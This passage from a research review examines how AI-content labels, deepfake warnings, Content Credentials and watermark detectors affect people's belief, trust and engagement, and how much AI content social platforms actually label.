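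Some of the lost belief in true claims may also have been reasonable. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and a viewer who learns that AI made the picture should stop counting it as evidence. She overcorrects only if she then believes the claim less than she would have from the caption alone. Every post in the experiment had a picture, so the results can't show whether viewers overcorrected.

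The effect on false claims with real photographs is more serious, because people often use old or cropped photographs to mislead others. Based on the estimates for accurate labels, labelling prevents about five false beliefs per hundred views of false posts with AI pictures, but causes about four per hundred views of false posts with real photographs. Labelling would therefore reduce false beliefs overall only if roughly half or more of the false posts people see had AI pictures. That threshold comes from one experiment and is imprecise, but it shows how labelling AI pictures could lose much of its benefit by making people more likely to believe false posts with real photographs.

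### What labels do to unlabelled posts

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two reasons why labels made false posts with photographs more convincing. One is the implied truth effect, in which people assume that the platform has checked whatever it hasn't labelled. The other is that the labels may have drawn people's attention to AI and away from other ways of misleading them. If people assumed that unlabelled posts were true, belief should also have risen for true posts with photographs. The experiment didn't detect a rise, but there may have been one too small to detect.

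In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) ran an experiment designed to test for this kind of spillover. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with pictures that AI had made or altered. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

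An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by 0.091. A label headed "Misleading" lowered it by 0.093, so the stronger word made no detectable difference. People who had seen labels elsewhere rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher, a rise about a fifth the size of the drop caused by a label.

The rise was clearest for authentic photographs, at 0.024, so people judged them slightly more accurately. For unlabelled AI pictures, the rise was 0.011 and could be due to chance. The most worrying version of the implied truth effect, in which labels make unlabelled AI fakes more believable, is therefore plausible but unproven here.

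Labelling some fakes can reduce average belief in fakes even if the spillover to unlabelled ones is real. Suppose a platform labels half of all fakes, which lowers their ratings by 0.091 and raises the ratings of the rest by the full 0.019. The average rating then falls by 0.036. On these figures, labelling would raise the average only if the platform labelled fewer than about one fake in six. This assumes the spillover stays the same size when labels are rare, but it would probably shrink.

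But an average counts all fakes as equally harmful. The researchers chose at random which pictures to label, but people who want to deceive will try to avoid labels. If labels mostly go to harmless pictures from honest creators, even a small increase in the credibility of unlabelled pictures could matter more than the average suggests.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used only photographs of real events, so they couldn't have found the increased belief in false claims accompanied by photographs that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in their study of headlines, perhaps because people treat pictures and text differently.

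### Why the size of the effect varies

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two surveys in late 2023 in which every picture was AI-generated and misleading. In the first, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which put the average person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of belief among those who didn't. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23. In the second survey, a label saying that AI had generated the picture and that it could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations.

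These results are good evidence that labels reduce belief in misleading pictures, even after the short unrelated task respondents did before answering. But stronger wording has an advantage when every post is misleading. To use such wording in a feed, a platform would first have to establish which posts are misleading, and it can't do that from a provenance signal.

Surveys of volunteers may also miss people who don't join online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it.

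In this study, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced people's interest in the policy the article discussed, but it didn't change their support for that policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) measured people's support for a policy, such as paying college athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of it. The message was about as persuasive when people knew that AI had written it as when they didn't. This makes sense, because readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it. Origin should matter much more for a picture of an explosion, which is evidence of an explosion only if a camera took it.

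Familiarity with generative AI could also change the effects of labels. In Wang and colleagues' mid-2024 survey, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI recently. The label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of the technology. Labels may therefore arouse less suspicion as AI pictures become common. That would reduce the unfair penalty on true claims but also weaken the protection against false ones.

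Some researchers have tried giving people information about the claims instead of their origin. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 81 people, adding a display of how much outside evidence supported each AI-written summary. The display made it much easier for people to tell true summaries from invented ones, but the researchers had set it to be right every time. When they tested the automatic version of the score separately, it was only slightly better than chance at identifying false answers.

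### Believing the warning and still believing the video

A person can accept that a video is fake and still let it influence what she thinks of someone. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the second, 275 Americans read a brief introduction to a fictional local official and watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which he admitted taking a bribe. Some saw an actor in the role, and others saw a deepfake with a different man's face. A comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

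Before watching the video, some people read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, while others read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. Afterwards, everyone rated whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Video | Warning | Guilty? | Deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
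| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence, measured against the group that couldn't hear the confession. This was a substantial reduction, but people still leaned towards thinking the official was guilty. The specific warning convinced far more people that the video was fake than the general warning did, but it didn't reduce blame any further. When the warning was wrongly applied to the real video, it protected a man who had confessed from blame.

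The fictional setting may explain part of this. Participants had almost nothing to go on except the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Still, the result held among people who said they believed the warning, and a third experiment produced a similar result with a different story, in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. People who had read that the video was a deepfake still leaned towards believing that someone had seen her eating a burger.

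Real politicians may face the same problem. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deceptive videos reduced support for the candidates they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully undo the damage. Stronger warnings may not help much either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports no added benefit from also undermining the credibility of the person in the video.

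A social media label would probably have less effect than these warnings, which explained what a deepfake is and which people read before the video started. A small label beside a video that is already playing competes with the confession for viewers' attention.

### Likes, shares and checking

Evidence from TikTok suggests that AI labels reduce audience approval. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Carney and colleagues later combined this analysis with eight experiments and concluded that disclosure reduces engagement. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a summary by the agency Sherlock Communications of what appears to be the same research, reports a 7% to 8% drop in likes.

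The reason seems to be that viewers feel less of a personal bond with the creator, with deception playing little part. Carney and colleagues found that disclosure weakened this bond, partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Labels that suggested more effort could reduce the loss. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) also found that adding an AI label to otherwise identical content reduced engagement, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. Engagement fell more for content made entirely by AI than for content that AI had only enhanced, and it fell most for emotional posts.

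A creator who discloses AI use may therefore lose likes to one who doesn't. *Drowning in AI Slop* points out that this could discourage disclosure. A drop in likes is also a poor measure of how well labels protect viewers, since a viewer who withholds a like from an AI-made cat video hasn't avoided any harm.

Other studies found no fall in engagement, or even a rise. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok in June 2025. But the labelled and unlabelled posts were different posts by different people, and some posts without an official label disclosed AI in a hashtag or description. Such a comparison could easily miss a fall of 7% or 8%. Carney and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is more informative, although other changes on TikTok at the time could have affected it.

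Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement even though people thought less of the videos' quality. Studies may disagree partly because researchers count different actions. A label could make people curious enough to watch or comment but less inclined to press "like".

In Wittenberg and colleagues' surveys, the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a misleading post. This is compatible with the TikTok results, because respondents saw one post from a stranger and had no existing bond with the creator for the label to weaken. The first survey was also too imprecise to rule out a small change, since its margin of error allowed for a fall in liking of up to 0.14 standard deviations. In that survey, the labels "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce people's stated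 willingness to share. People may have taken those labels as a reason not to share, and "AI-generated" only as information.

More detailed labels don't seem to change this. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, AI pictures with labels at three levels of detail. The shortest label said only "AI-generated". A longer one described the picture and named the AI model, and the longest added that the picture might not accurately represent real events.

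People found the longest label clearer than the shortest, by 0.7 on a five-point scale, and more informative, by 1.1. They were no less likely to say they would like or share the picture, and didn't find it significantly less believable, despite the longest label's added caution about real events. The researchers conclude that platforms can use detailed labels without losing engagement. But every AI picture in their experiment had a label, so the results don't show how engagement would compare with no label.

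A label could still be useful if it led people to check a doubtful post. In Wittenberg and colleagues' surveys, "AI-generated" didn't make people more interested in looking for more information, and several other labels made them less interested. That may be sensible, since there is little reason to research an event that probably never happened. The result also fits the idea that people treat the label as an answer.

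In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the subject of a picture mattered more than the amount of information on its label. However detailed the label was, people were more inclined to look for information about pictures of protests, police and robot troops than about portraits or pictures of mountains and animals.

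## Content Credentials and tools the reader must open

Content Credentials hold more information than an AI label, but most of it appears only after someone taps an icon. Checking for an invisible watermark takes a separate tool. Readers trust a news outlet somewhat more when they can see where its pictures came from, but the main evidence for this is an experiment that showed them the details without requiring a click.

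### Four levels of detail

C2PA recommends four levels of display. Level 1 is a small icon showing that a file has Content Credentials. Level 2 is a short summary of who signed the file and how it originated, for example in an AI generator. Level 3 adds the file's editing history and any other files used to make it. Level 4 shows the full technical record for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers.

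On a computer, the reader hovers over the icon or clicks it to open the summary, and can then open the full history. On a phone, even the icon may stay hidden until the reader taps the picture, and on a video it may fade during playback. To reach Level 4, the reader usually has to leave the page and use a separate inspection tool.

Social media platforms don't all display Content Credentials in the same way. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted the same picture, with Content Credentials attached, on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically, and selecting it opened the details. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader switched on an AI label, which viewers could then select for more information.

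C2PA still lists user research among its open issues. Norwegian newsrooms that wanted to adopt the standard also had unanswered questions about how and when to show credentials to readers, according to Project Reynir's *Reynir Report Fall 2025* (2025).

### Six outlets and 6,114 readers

In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested three amounts of provenance detail on 6,114 adults in late 2024. Each person saw previews of three articles from a widely trusted outlet in their own country and three from a less trusted one: CBS News and HuffPost in the United States, BBC News and The Sun in the United Kingdom, or NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway.

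Each participant saw one of four versions of the pictures, chosen at random for each outlet. The first had nothing under the pictures, and the second had only the Content Credentials logo. The third added details such as the photographer, date and place, and the fourth also described how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits it had made. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they generally trusted information from that outlet. They also rated whether its images were fair, accurate and unbiased, and whether it was clear where the pictures came from.

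| Shown under the picture | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the picture's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The table gives the difference in points from previews without credentials, and every increase was statistically significant. Trust averaged about 3.9 without credentials, so the full panel raised it to about 4.4. That increase is roughly half the gap of about one point between the more and less trusted outlets. The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets.

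Less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail (p = 0.037). This could help an honest outlet that is unfairly distrusted. But credentials cover how a picture was made, not the quality of the reporting around it, so a careless outlet could benefit just as much.

The experiment's most important limit is that the researchers used only authentic stock and news photographs and deliberately left out AI-generated pictures. It therefore shows that credentials raise trust, but it can't show that they help people reject fakes. Someone who had learned to tell well-documented pictures from doubtful ones would have given the same answers as someone who trusted any picture with a panel under it.

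There is some reason to suspect the second. When a detail about a picture wasn't public, the researchers supplied one, and they used the same placeholder text to describe edits throughout. Participants couldn't check any of it. They seem to have responded to the presence of details, and a dishonest publisher could provide details too.

The fullest version also combined several kinds of information, so readers may have liked the statement that journalists had checked the picture more than anything a cryptographic signature adds. An outlet could print that statement in an ordinary caption.

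Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that the label was prominent and probably seemed more effective in the study than it would be on a real news site. News organizations in early trials have preferred smaller labels with less detail. The researchers suggest showing only the logo at first and letting interested readers open the rest, which is close to what C2PA recommends. But most readers would then see only the logo, the version that had the least effect.

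### How many people ask for more

A smaller experiment hints at how many readers would go further. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people in the UK and the US choose and read news articles on a prototype site. One group saw a simplified C2PA label with the pictures. Two groups saw a new label that graded the picture's documentation with a letter, like the nutrition scores on food packets. The fourth group saw no label.

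Readers could click the label or a question mark beside it to find out what it meant. Only 4% did so for the C2PA label, and 2% and 6% for the two versions of the graded label. These percentages are very imprecise, with roughly 50 people in each group, but they are consistent with how rarely people open the panel behind a browser's padlock.

Based on the figures from Trattner and colleagues, if 4% of readers opened the full panel and the rest saw only the logo, trust would rise by an average of about 0.14 points (0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.13), barely more than the 0.13 points from the logo alone. This is only a rough estimate, because people who choose to open a panel may react to it differently from people who are shown it.

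Many participants who didn't ask for an explanation needed one. Across the three labels, 44% of participants thought the label showed how trustworthy the article was, although it concerned only the picture. This figure probably understates the confusion, because Forstner and colleagues accepted "how trustworthy the image is" and "how much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers, while the C2PA label showed only that information about the picture's origin was available.

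The misunderstanding may also have affected people's judgement. None of the labels significantly changed trust in the pictures, but all three raised trust in the articles. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing carries over to another. If this also happens on real news sites, an accurate credential on a photograph could make people more likely to trust a false story beneath it.

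### When the record is incomplete or invalid

An earlier experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), included deceptive pictures. In it, 595 social media users in the US and the UK scrolled through a mock feed resembling Twitter and rated how much they trusted each picture or video and whether they believed the claim that came with it. They then saw the same feed with provenance information they could open, and rated everything again.

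Some of the media were accurate, while others were misleading because of heavy editing or a deceptive caption. The researchers also varied the credentials, which were normal for some items and incomplete or invalid for others.

Provenance information generally made people more doubtful of deceptive media. It worked best on composites, which combine two or more pictures or videos, because the provenance record showed the separate sources. Results for other media were mixed, which makes sense because a real photograph with a false caption can have a record that shows nothing suspicious.

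Some corrections went too far, leaving people's judgments of honest posts less accurate. Incomplete and invalid records also lowered trust and belief compared with normal records, and in some cases led people to disbelieve honest media. Feng and colleagues report that participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. When a record is broken, software can't verify the file's history, but the picture may still match its caption.

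Changing the icon and the terminology made no significant difference. Participants asked for quicker ways to judge credibility, which is understandable in a fast-moving feed but hard to provide when the information needs careful reading.

Everyone rated the same posts twice, so some people may have guessed that the new information was supposed to change their minds. That would exaggerate the overall shifts, but it doesn't easily explain why invalid records lowered trust more than normal ones.

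Broken records are also likely to be common until more software supports credentials, according to C2PA. It gives the example of a photograph signed by a camera and then lightly edited in a program that doesn't support the standard. In that case, C2PA suggests showing the camera's original record with a warning that the provenance is incomplete. Evidence from Feng and colleagues suggests that this warning could make an honest photographer's picture seem less credible than if it had no credentials.

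For records with worse damage, which may indicate tampering, C2PA recommends either showing an error message or hiding the record from viewers. Hiding it would avoid some unfair suspicion, but it would also make a file with a tampered record look the same as a file that never had a record.

Sometimes the software that reads the record is at fault. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app may reject Content Credentials made under an older version of the standard or by a product that isn't on C2PA's approved list. The app also doesn't support records stored separately from the file. A reader who sees "invalid" would need to know this to realise that the picture could be genuine.

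In *Usable News Authentication* (2024), Francis, Barwulor and colleagues had 160 people read news articles, then switch on a provenance tool and read them again. A failed check displayed graphically significantly affected how accurate people thought the article was. But the researchers told everyone to switch on the tool, so the study doesn't show how many people would do so on their own.

### The BBC's live trial

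*Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes a BBC trial of Content Credentials with real readers. Some BBC News articles had an expandable panel beneath their pictures and videos. The trial focused on material from the public, which BBC Verify, the broadcaster's verification team, had checked by hand. For example, journalists had compared locations and weather and searched for earlier copies online. The panel showed what they had checked, and the BBC signed that information together with the file.

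In a BBC study summarised by Trattner and colleagues, 83% of participants said the credentials increased their trust and 96% found them useful. These figures appear to come from the live trial, which gathered feedback only from readers who had used the panel. People who open a panel about how journalists verified a picture already care about the subject, and those who also answer questions about it probably care more. The 83% therefore can't be applied to everyone who read the articles, most of whom may never have noticed the panel.

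The BBC's earlier user research didn't require people to open anything, and its results were much weaker. Bevan and colleagues report that showing provenance information had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase. In a survey of 200 people, however, 89% agreed that showing the information was useful.

The BBC researchers also compared three kinds of picture. Without provenance information, people trusted pictures from the public most and the BBC's editorial pictures least, but with it they trusted all three kinds equally. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, a report on a talk by two of the researchers, adds that trust rose significantly among people who didn't use the BBC but changed little among regular users, who already trusted it.

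Trattner and colleagues found the reverse for pictures, where credibility rose more among people who already used the outlet. The difference was small and the two projects measured trust in different ways, so it is too early to say whether credentials would win over new readers.

### Who uses the checking tools

Outside news sites, people who want to know where a file came from usually have to take it to a checking tool. Some evidence suggests that such tools help those who use them. *Helping users to assess content online*, a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an experiment on a simulated platform. Tools for users generally helped people identify false content more than labels did, and combining the two worked best. Neither significantly reduced trust in true information. These results are better than those for AI labels alone in some experiments,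 but a simulation leaves out much of what distracts people on a real platform.

According to Google figures reported by IT Brief New Zealand, by May 2026 people had used the Gemini app to check files for the company's SynthID watermark 50 million times, and Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. Google (2026) says millions of people use the check.

That works out at one check for every 2,000 watermarked images and videos, which suggests that checking is still rare compared with the amount of AI content. The ratio isn't the share of AI pictures that somebody checked, because people also check real photographs and other companies' content, and many AI pictures never leave the phone of the person who made them. We also can't tell from the figures whether the 50 million checks came mostly from many people trying the feature once or from a smaller number who use it regularly.

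Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, writes that fact-checkers and journalists often use SynthID tools. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) lists banks, insurers, teachers and "internet sleuths" as users of AI detectors in general, including those that analyse the content instead of looking for a watermark. All of these people have a reason to check, and many do it as part of their job, while someone scrolling through videos has much less reason to.

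Checking also takes effort. To check a two-minute video from a social media app in Gemini, a viewer has to save it, cut it to the permitted length, sign in and upload it. If the result is negative, she still has to rule out other companies' AI tools. The association of European public broadcasters (EBU 2026) describes separate detectors from Meta and TikTok, each with its own limits on file size. OpenAI's tool doesn't accept video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a video and hope that the result applies to the rest of it.

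Google has been removing some of these steps. In May 2026, it extended SynthID checks to its Chrome browser and to search features such as Lens and Circle to Search, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. People can now check a picture where they find it. The figure of 50 million dates from the same month, so it doesn't show whether the change led more people to check. People also still have to suspect a picture before they check it, and a convincing fake gives them little reason to.

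### Detectors that give the wrong answer

A tool can also fail without giving any sign of it. In July 2026, Schenk and other staff at Lead Stories noticed that Gemini had given contradictory answers about one video. They tested it with real and AI-generated pictures and videos, uploading two files in each chat. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when they asked about the second. As a result, it missed the watermark in an AI picture uploaded after a real photograph, and reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after an AI-generated file.

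Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. The fact-checkers had found it by checking the same video in several chats. Most people would have no reason to repeat a check that had just given them a clear answer.

Ordinary edits cause other errors. EBU cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. People routinely crop pictures before sharing them, often without meaning to hide anything.

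In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a test of 13 companies that Indicator ran with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made by the company's own AI tool. The other five detectors each missed at least one image. Indicator described them as "fooled", so the testers had probably altered some of the images first.

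### What "not detected" means

A detected watermark is strong evidence that the company's AI tool processed the file, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. OpenAI warns on its help page that a signal alone can't establish whether its tools generated the content or only edited it, or whether the content is accurate. A real photograph retouched in ChatGPT could therefore produce a positive result.

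A negative result is harder to interpret, and the companies explain it differently. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no watermark, the picture or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but that another company's AI could have made it. The quoted claim is too strong, because the same page says a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and EBU saw the detector miss a Google AI image that someone had photographed from a screen.

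OpenAI is more careful, saying only that the tool found no signal from OpenAI and listing reasons OpenAI's tools could still have processed the file. The file may be older than the watermarks or come from a product that doesn't add them. Later editing or compression may have damaged the watermark, and uploading or converting the file may have stripped its Content Credentials.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how ordinary users interpret "not detected". Experiments on AI labels give some cause for concern, because participants became more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled photographs. A person who makes the effort to check a file may be even more inclined to treat the answer as final.

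A negative result from the detector is only weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose people check 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 500 are AI-generated, including 100 made with Google's tools. If the detector catches 90 of those 100 and flags nothing else, 410 of the remaining 910 pictures are AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 45%.

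If the same detector covered companies that had made 400 of the 500 AI pictures, and still caught 90% of them, a negative result would lower the chance that a picture was AI-generated to 22%. This is the best argument for detectors that recognise several companies' watermarks. But the 22% figure applies to deceptive pictures only if the people who make them use the same AI tools as everyone else. If they choose tools that add no watermark, readers learn less from a negative result on those pictures, where it matters most.

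## How much AI content platforms label

Few people run a picture through a detector, so most viewers learn that a post is AI-generated only if the platform labels it. Platforms label a larger share of AI content than they did in 2025. But in the most detailed audit so far, they had not labeled two thirds of the deepfakes that appeared in searches on subjects such as war and migrants.

### From the AI tool to the screen

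Automatic labeling usually works only if the AI tool writes a mark into the file, the mark survives editing and uploading, the platform reads it, and the app shows a label where people will see it. Creators can also declare that they used AI, but those who want to deceive have no reason to.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026. Fifteen contained marks that software could read, but the two from Luma had only a visible watermark.

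Platforms often remove provenance signals from AI-generated content. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from OpenAI's Sora that had Content Credentials. All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

A platform can read a file's credentials before removing them, so its own viewers may still see a label. But anyone who downloads the platform's copy and posts it elsewhere will be posting a file without credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original marks were gone, although the signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors use had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the downloaded files. TikTok (2025) also announced an invisible watermark for content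 made with its AI tools, but only TikTok can read it.

A platform will miss an intact mark if it checks only for a different kind. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that OpenAI and Google record AI use in a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI records it in an ordinary metadata field. In March 2026, LinkedIn apparently read only the manifests, and Instagram only the metadata field. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests.

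### Audits with test uploads

In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI pictures and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, but it labelled only 55% of the AI pictures. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest missed Google's content. Each platform therefore probably scored 67% because it failed to recognise one company's files. Labelling also depended on which device the tester uploaded from.

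Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files that September and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the videos.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
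| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The platforms in the September test labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Without Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark, the figure is 65% (34 of 52).

Instagram's improvement looks real. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, including four with C2PA manifests, so it has probably started to read these manifests. YouTube was less consistent, recognising everything from OpenAI in March but missing the one OpenAI video in the September test. The September figures are too imprecise to rank the platforms because they come from so few files, all from one account.

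The test was also easy, because the researchers uploaded the files just as they came from the AI tools. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the metadata first.

### Deepfakes in recommended posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues also studied how often recommended posts carried labels. At the end of August 2026 they opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and collected 10,722 posts. Fifteen of their search terms were about subjects where deception could harm the public, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and another five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

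The researchers then drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and looked for signs of AI. At least two of them assessed each post and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a post as a deepfake if it contained generated or manipulated images that a viewer with little digital experience could mistake for real after watching once at normal speed.

The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects. Platforms had labeled 14 of them (33%), but with so few deepfakes the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also found invented war footage and fake segments hidden inside longer compilations.

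Labels were much more common on AI content from the AI-related searches. People who write "madewithai" in a caption aren't trying to fool anyone, so they may be more likely to declare their use of AI or leave the metadata intact. Labelling therefore probably works best on posts that already mention AI, where viewers have the least need for a label.

The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts, including labelled ones, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. Platforms were already recommending these posts, so a typical deepfake probably reaches far fewer people.

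The researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI-generated only if it showed clear signs. Five posts they judged unclear or free of such signs carried an AI label. Either the researchers overlooked AI content or somebody mislabelled human work, and an outsider can't tell which.

Labelling seems to have improved. Across all the searches, 58% of the posts that the researchers identified as AI-generated or computer-rendered had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. Earlier studies found labels on about half of AI posts at best, and creators had added most of those labels. In the new data, creators added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

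### Where the label appears

A post can have a label that most viewers never see. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly, but 40% of Instagram's and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away.

Both companies have made some labels easier to see. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that labels on realistic AI content would move to just below the player for long videos and onto the picture for Shorts. Labels on cartoons and slightly altered videos would stay in the description. Instagram's website showed no AI labels in 2025 but displayed them by August 2026.

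The wording still differs between apps. X uses "Made with AI", with no further explanation. TikTok uses "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the creator adds the label and "Contains AI-generated media" when the platform does. Instagram uses "AI info" on the post, or "Likely made with AI" in the description. YouTube uses "AI", sometimes with a source in the description, such as "Info from OpenAI".

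Platforms also disagree about what to label. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 platforms in mid-2025. Eighteen described disclosing or labelling AI content, and only nine defined it. TikTok's definition covered anything that AI had generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covered only work that AI had mostly or entirely produced. A picture retouched with AI could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

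### A trillion label views

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) provides rare data on how people respond to labels on real platforms. During 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times, and people tapped or otherwise interacted with it about 60 million times. Facebook displayed the label 380 billion times, and people interacted with it 26 million times.

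Across both platforms, that is about one interaction for every 16,000 displays, or 0.006%. People opened the panel behind Chrome's padlock more often, on 0.02% of page loads. Meta counts a view whenever the app displays the label, whether or not anyone looks at it, and a person can read "AI info" without tapping it. But almost nobody sees any detail behind the label. About 96% of the labelled items on Instagram got no interaction with the label during those 29 days.

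Platforms' totals for labelled content don't show what share of AI content they label. TikTok had helped label over 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, and C2PA (2026) put TikTok's total at more than 3 billion pieces of content in July 2026. To calculate the share, we would also need to know how many AI posts TikTok had missed. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people generate at least 6.2 billion AI videos a year with the services it could count. That estimate can't be used as the number of AI posts on TikTok, because many of those videos never appear there and others may appear several times.

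An EU database of moderation decisions almost certainly leaves out most AI labels. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, found about 1.42 million labels among the database's 153 million decisions on synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. By comparison, Instagram alone had more than 330 million labelled items worldwide in a single month.

### What a missing label tells the viewer

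Suppose that 20% of posts are AI-generated and that a platform labels 33% of those and no human posts. Of 10,000 posts, 2,000 are AI-generated, and 660 of those have a label. Of the 9,340 unlabelled posts, 1,340 are AI-generated, or about 14%. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a post is AI-generated only from 20% to 14%. If the platform labelled 95% of AI-generated posts instead, 100 of the 8,100 unlabelled posts would be AI-generated, or about 1%.

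The 20% is an assumption, and the real share varies widely. The video-editing company Kapwing found that 21% of the first 500 Shorts shown to a new YouTube account were AI-generated, The Decoder reports. For a new TikTok account, Kapwing's figure was 59%, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, though this may include compilations in which only the script and voice came from AI. If 59% of posts were AI-generated and a third of those were labelled, about half of all unlabelled posts would be AI-generated.

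High coverage gives viewers a good reason to trust unlabelled posts, which helps anyone who can avoid the label. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 AI posts are deliberate fakes whose makers remove every mark, and that the platform never catches them. These fakes make up 1.1% of unlabelled posts when coverage is 33%, and 1.2% when it is 95%. Their share rises because better coverage removes other AI posts from the unlabelled group but leaves the fakes in it.

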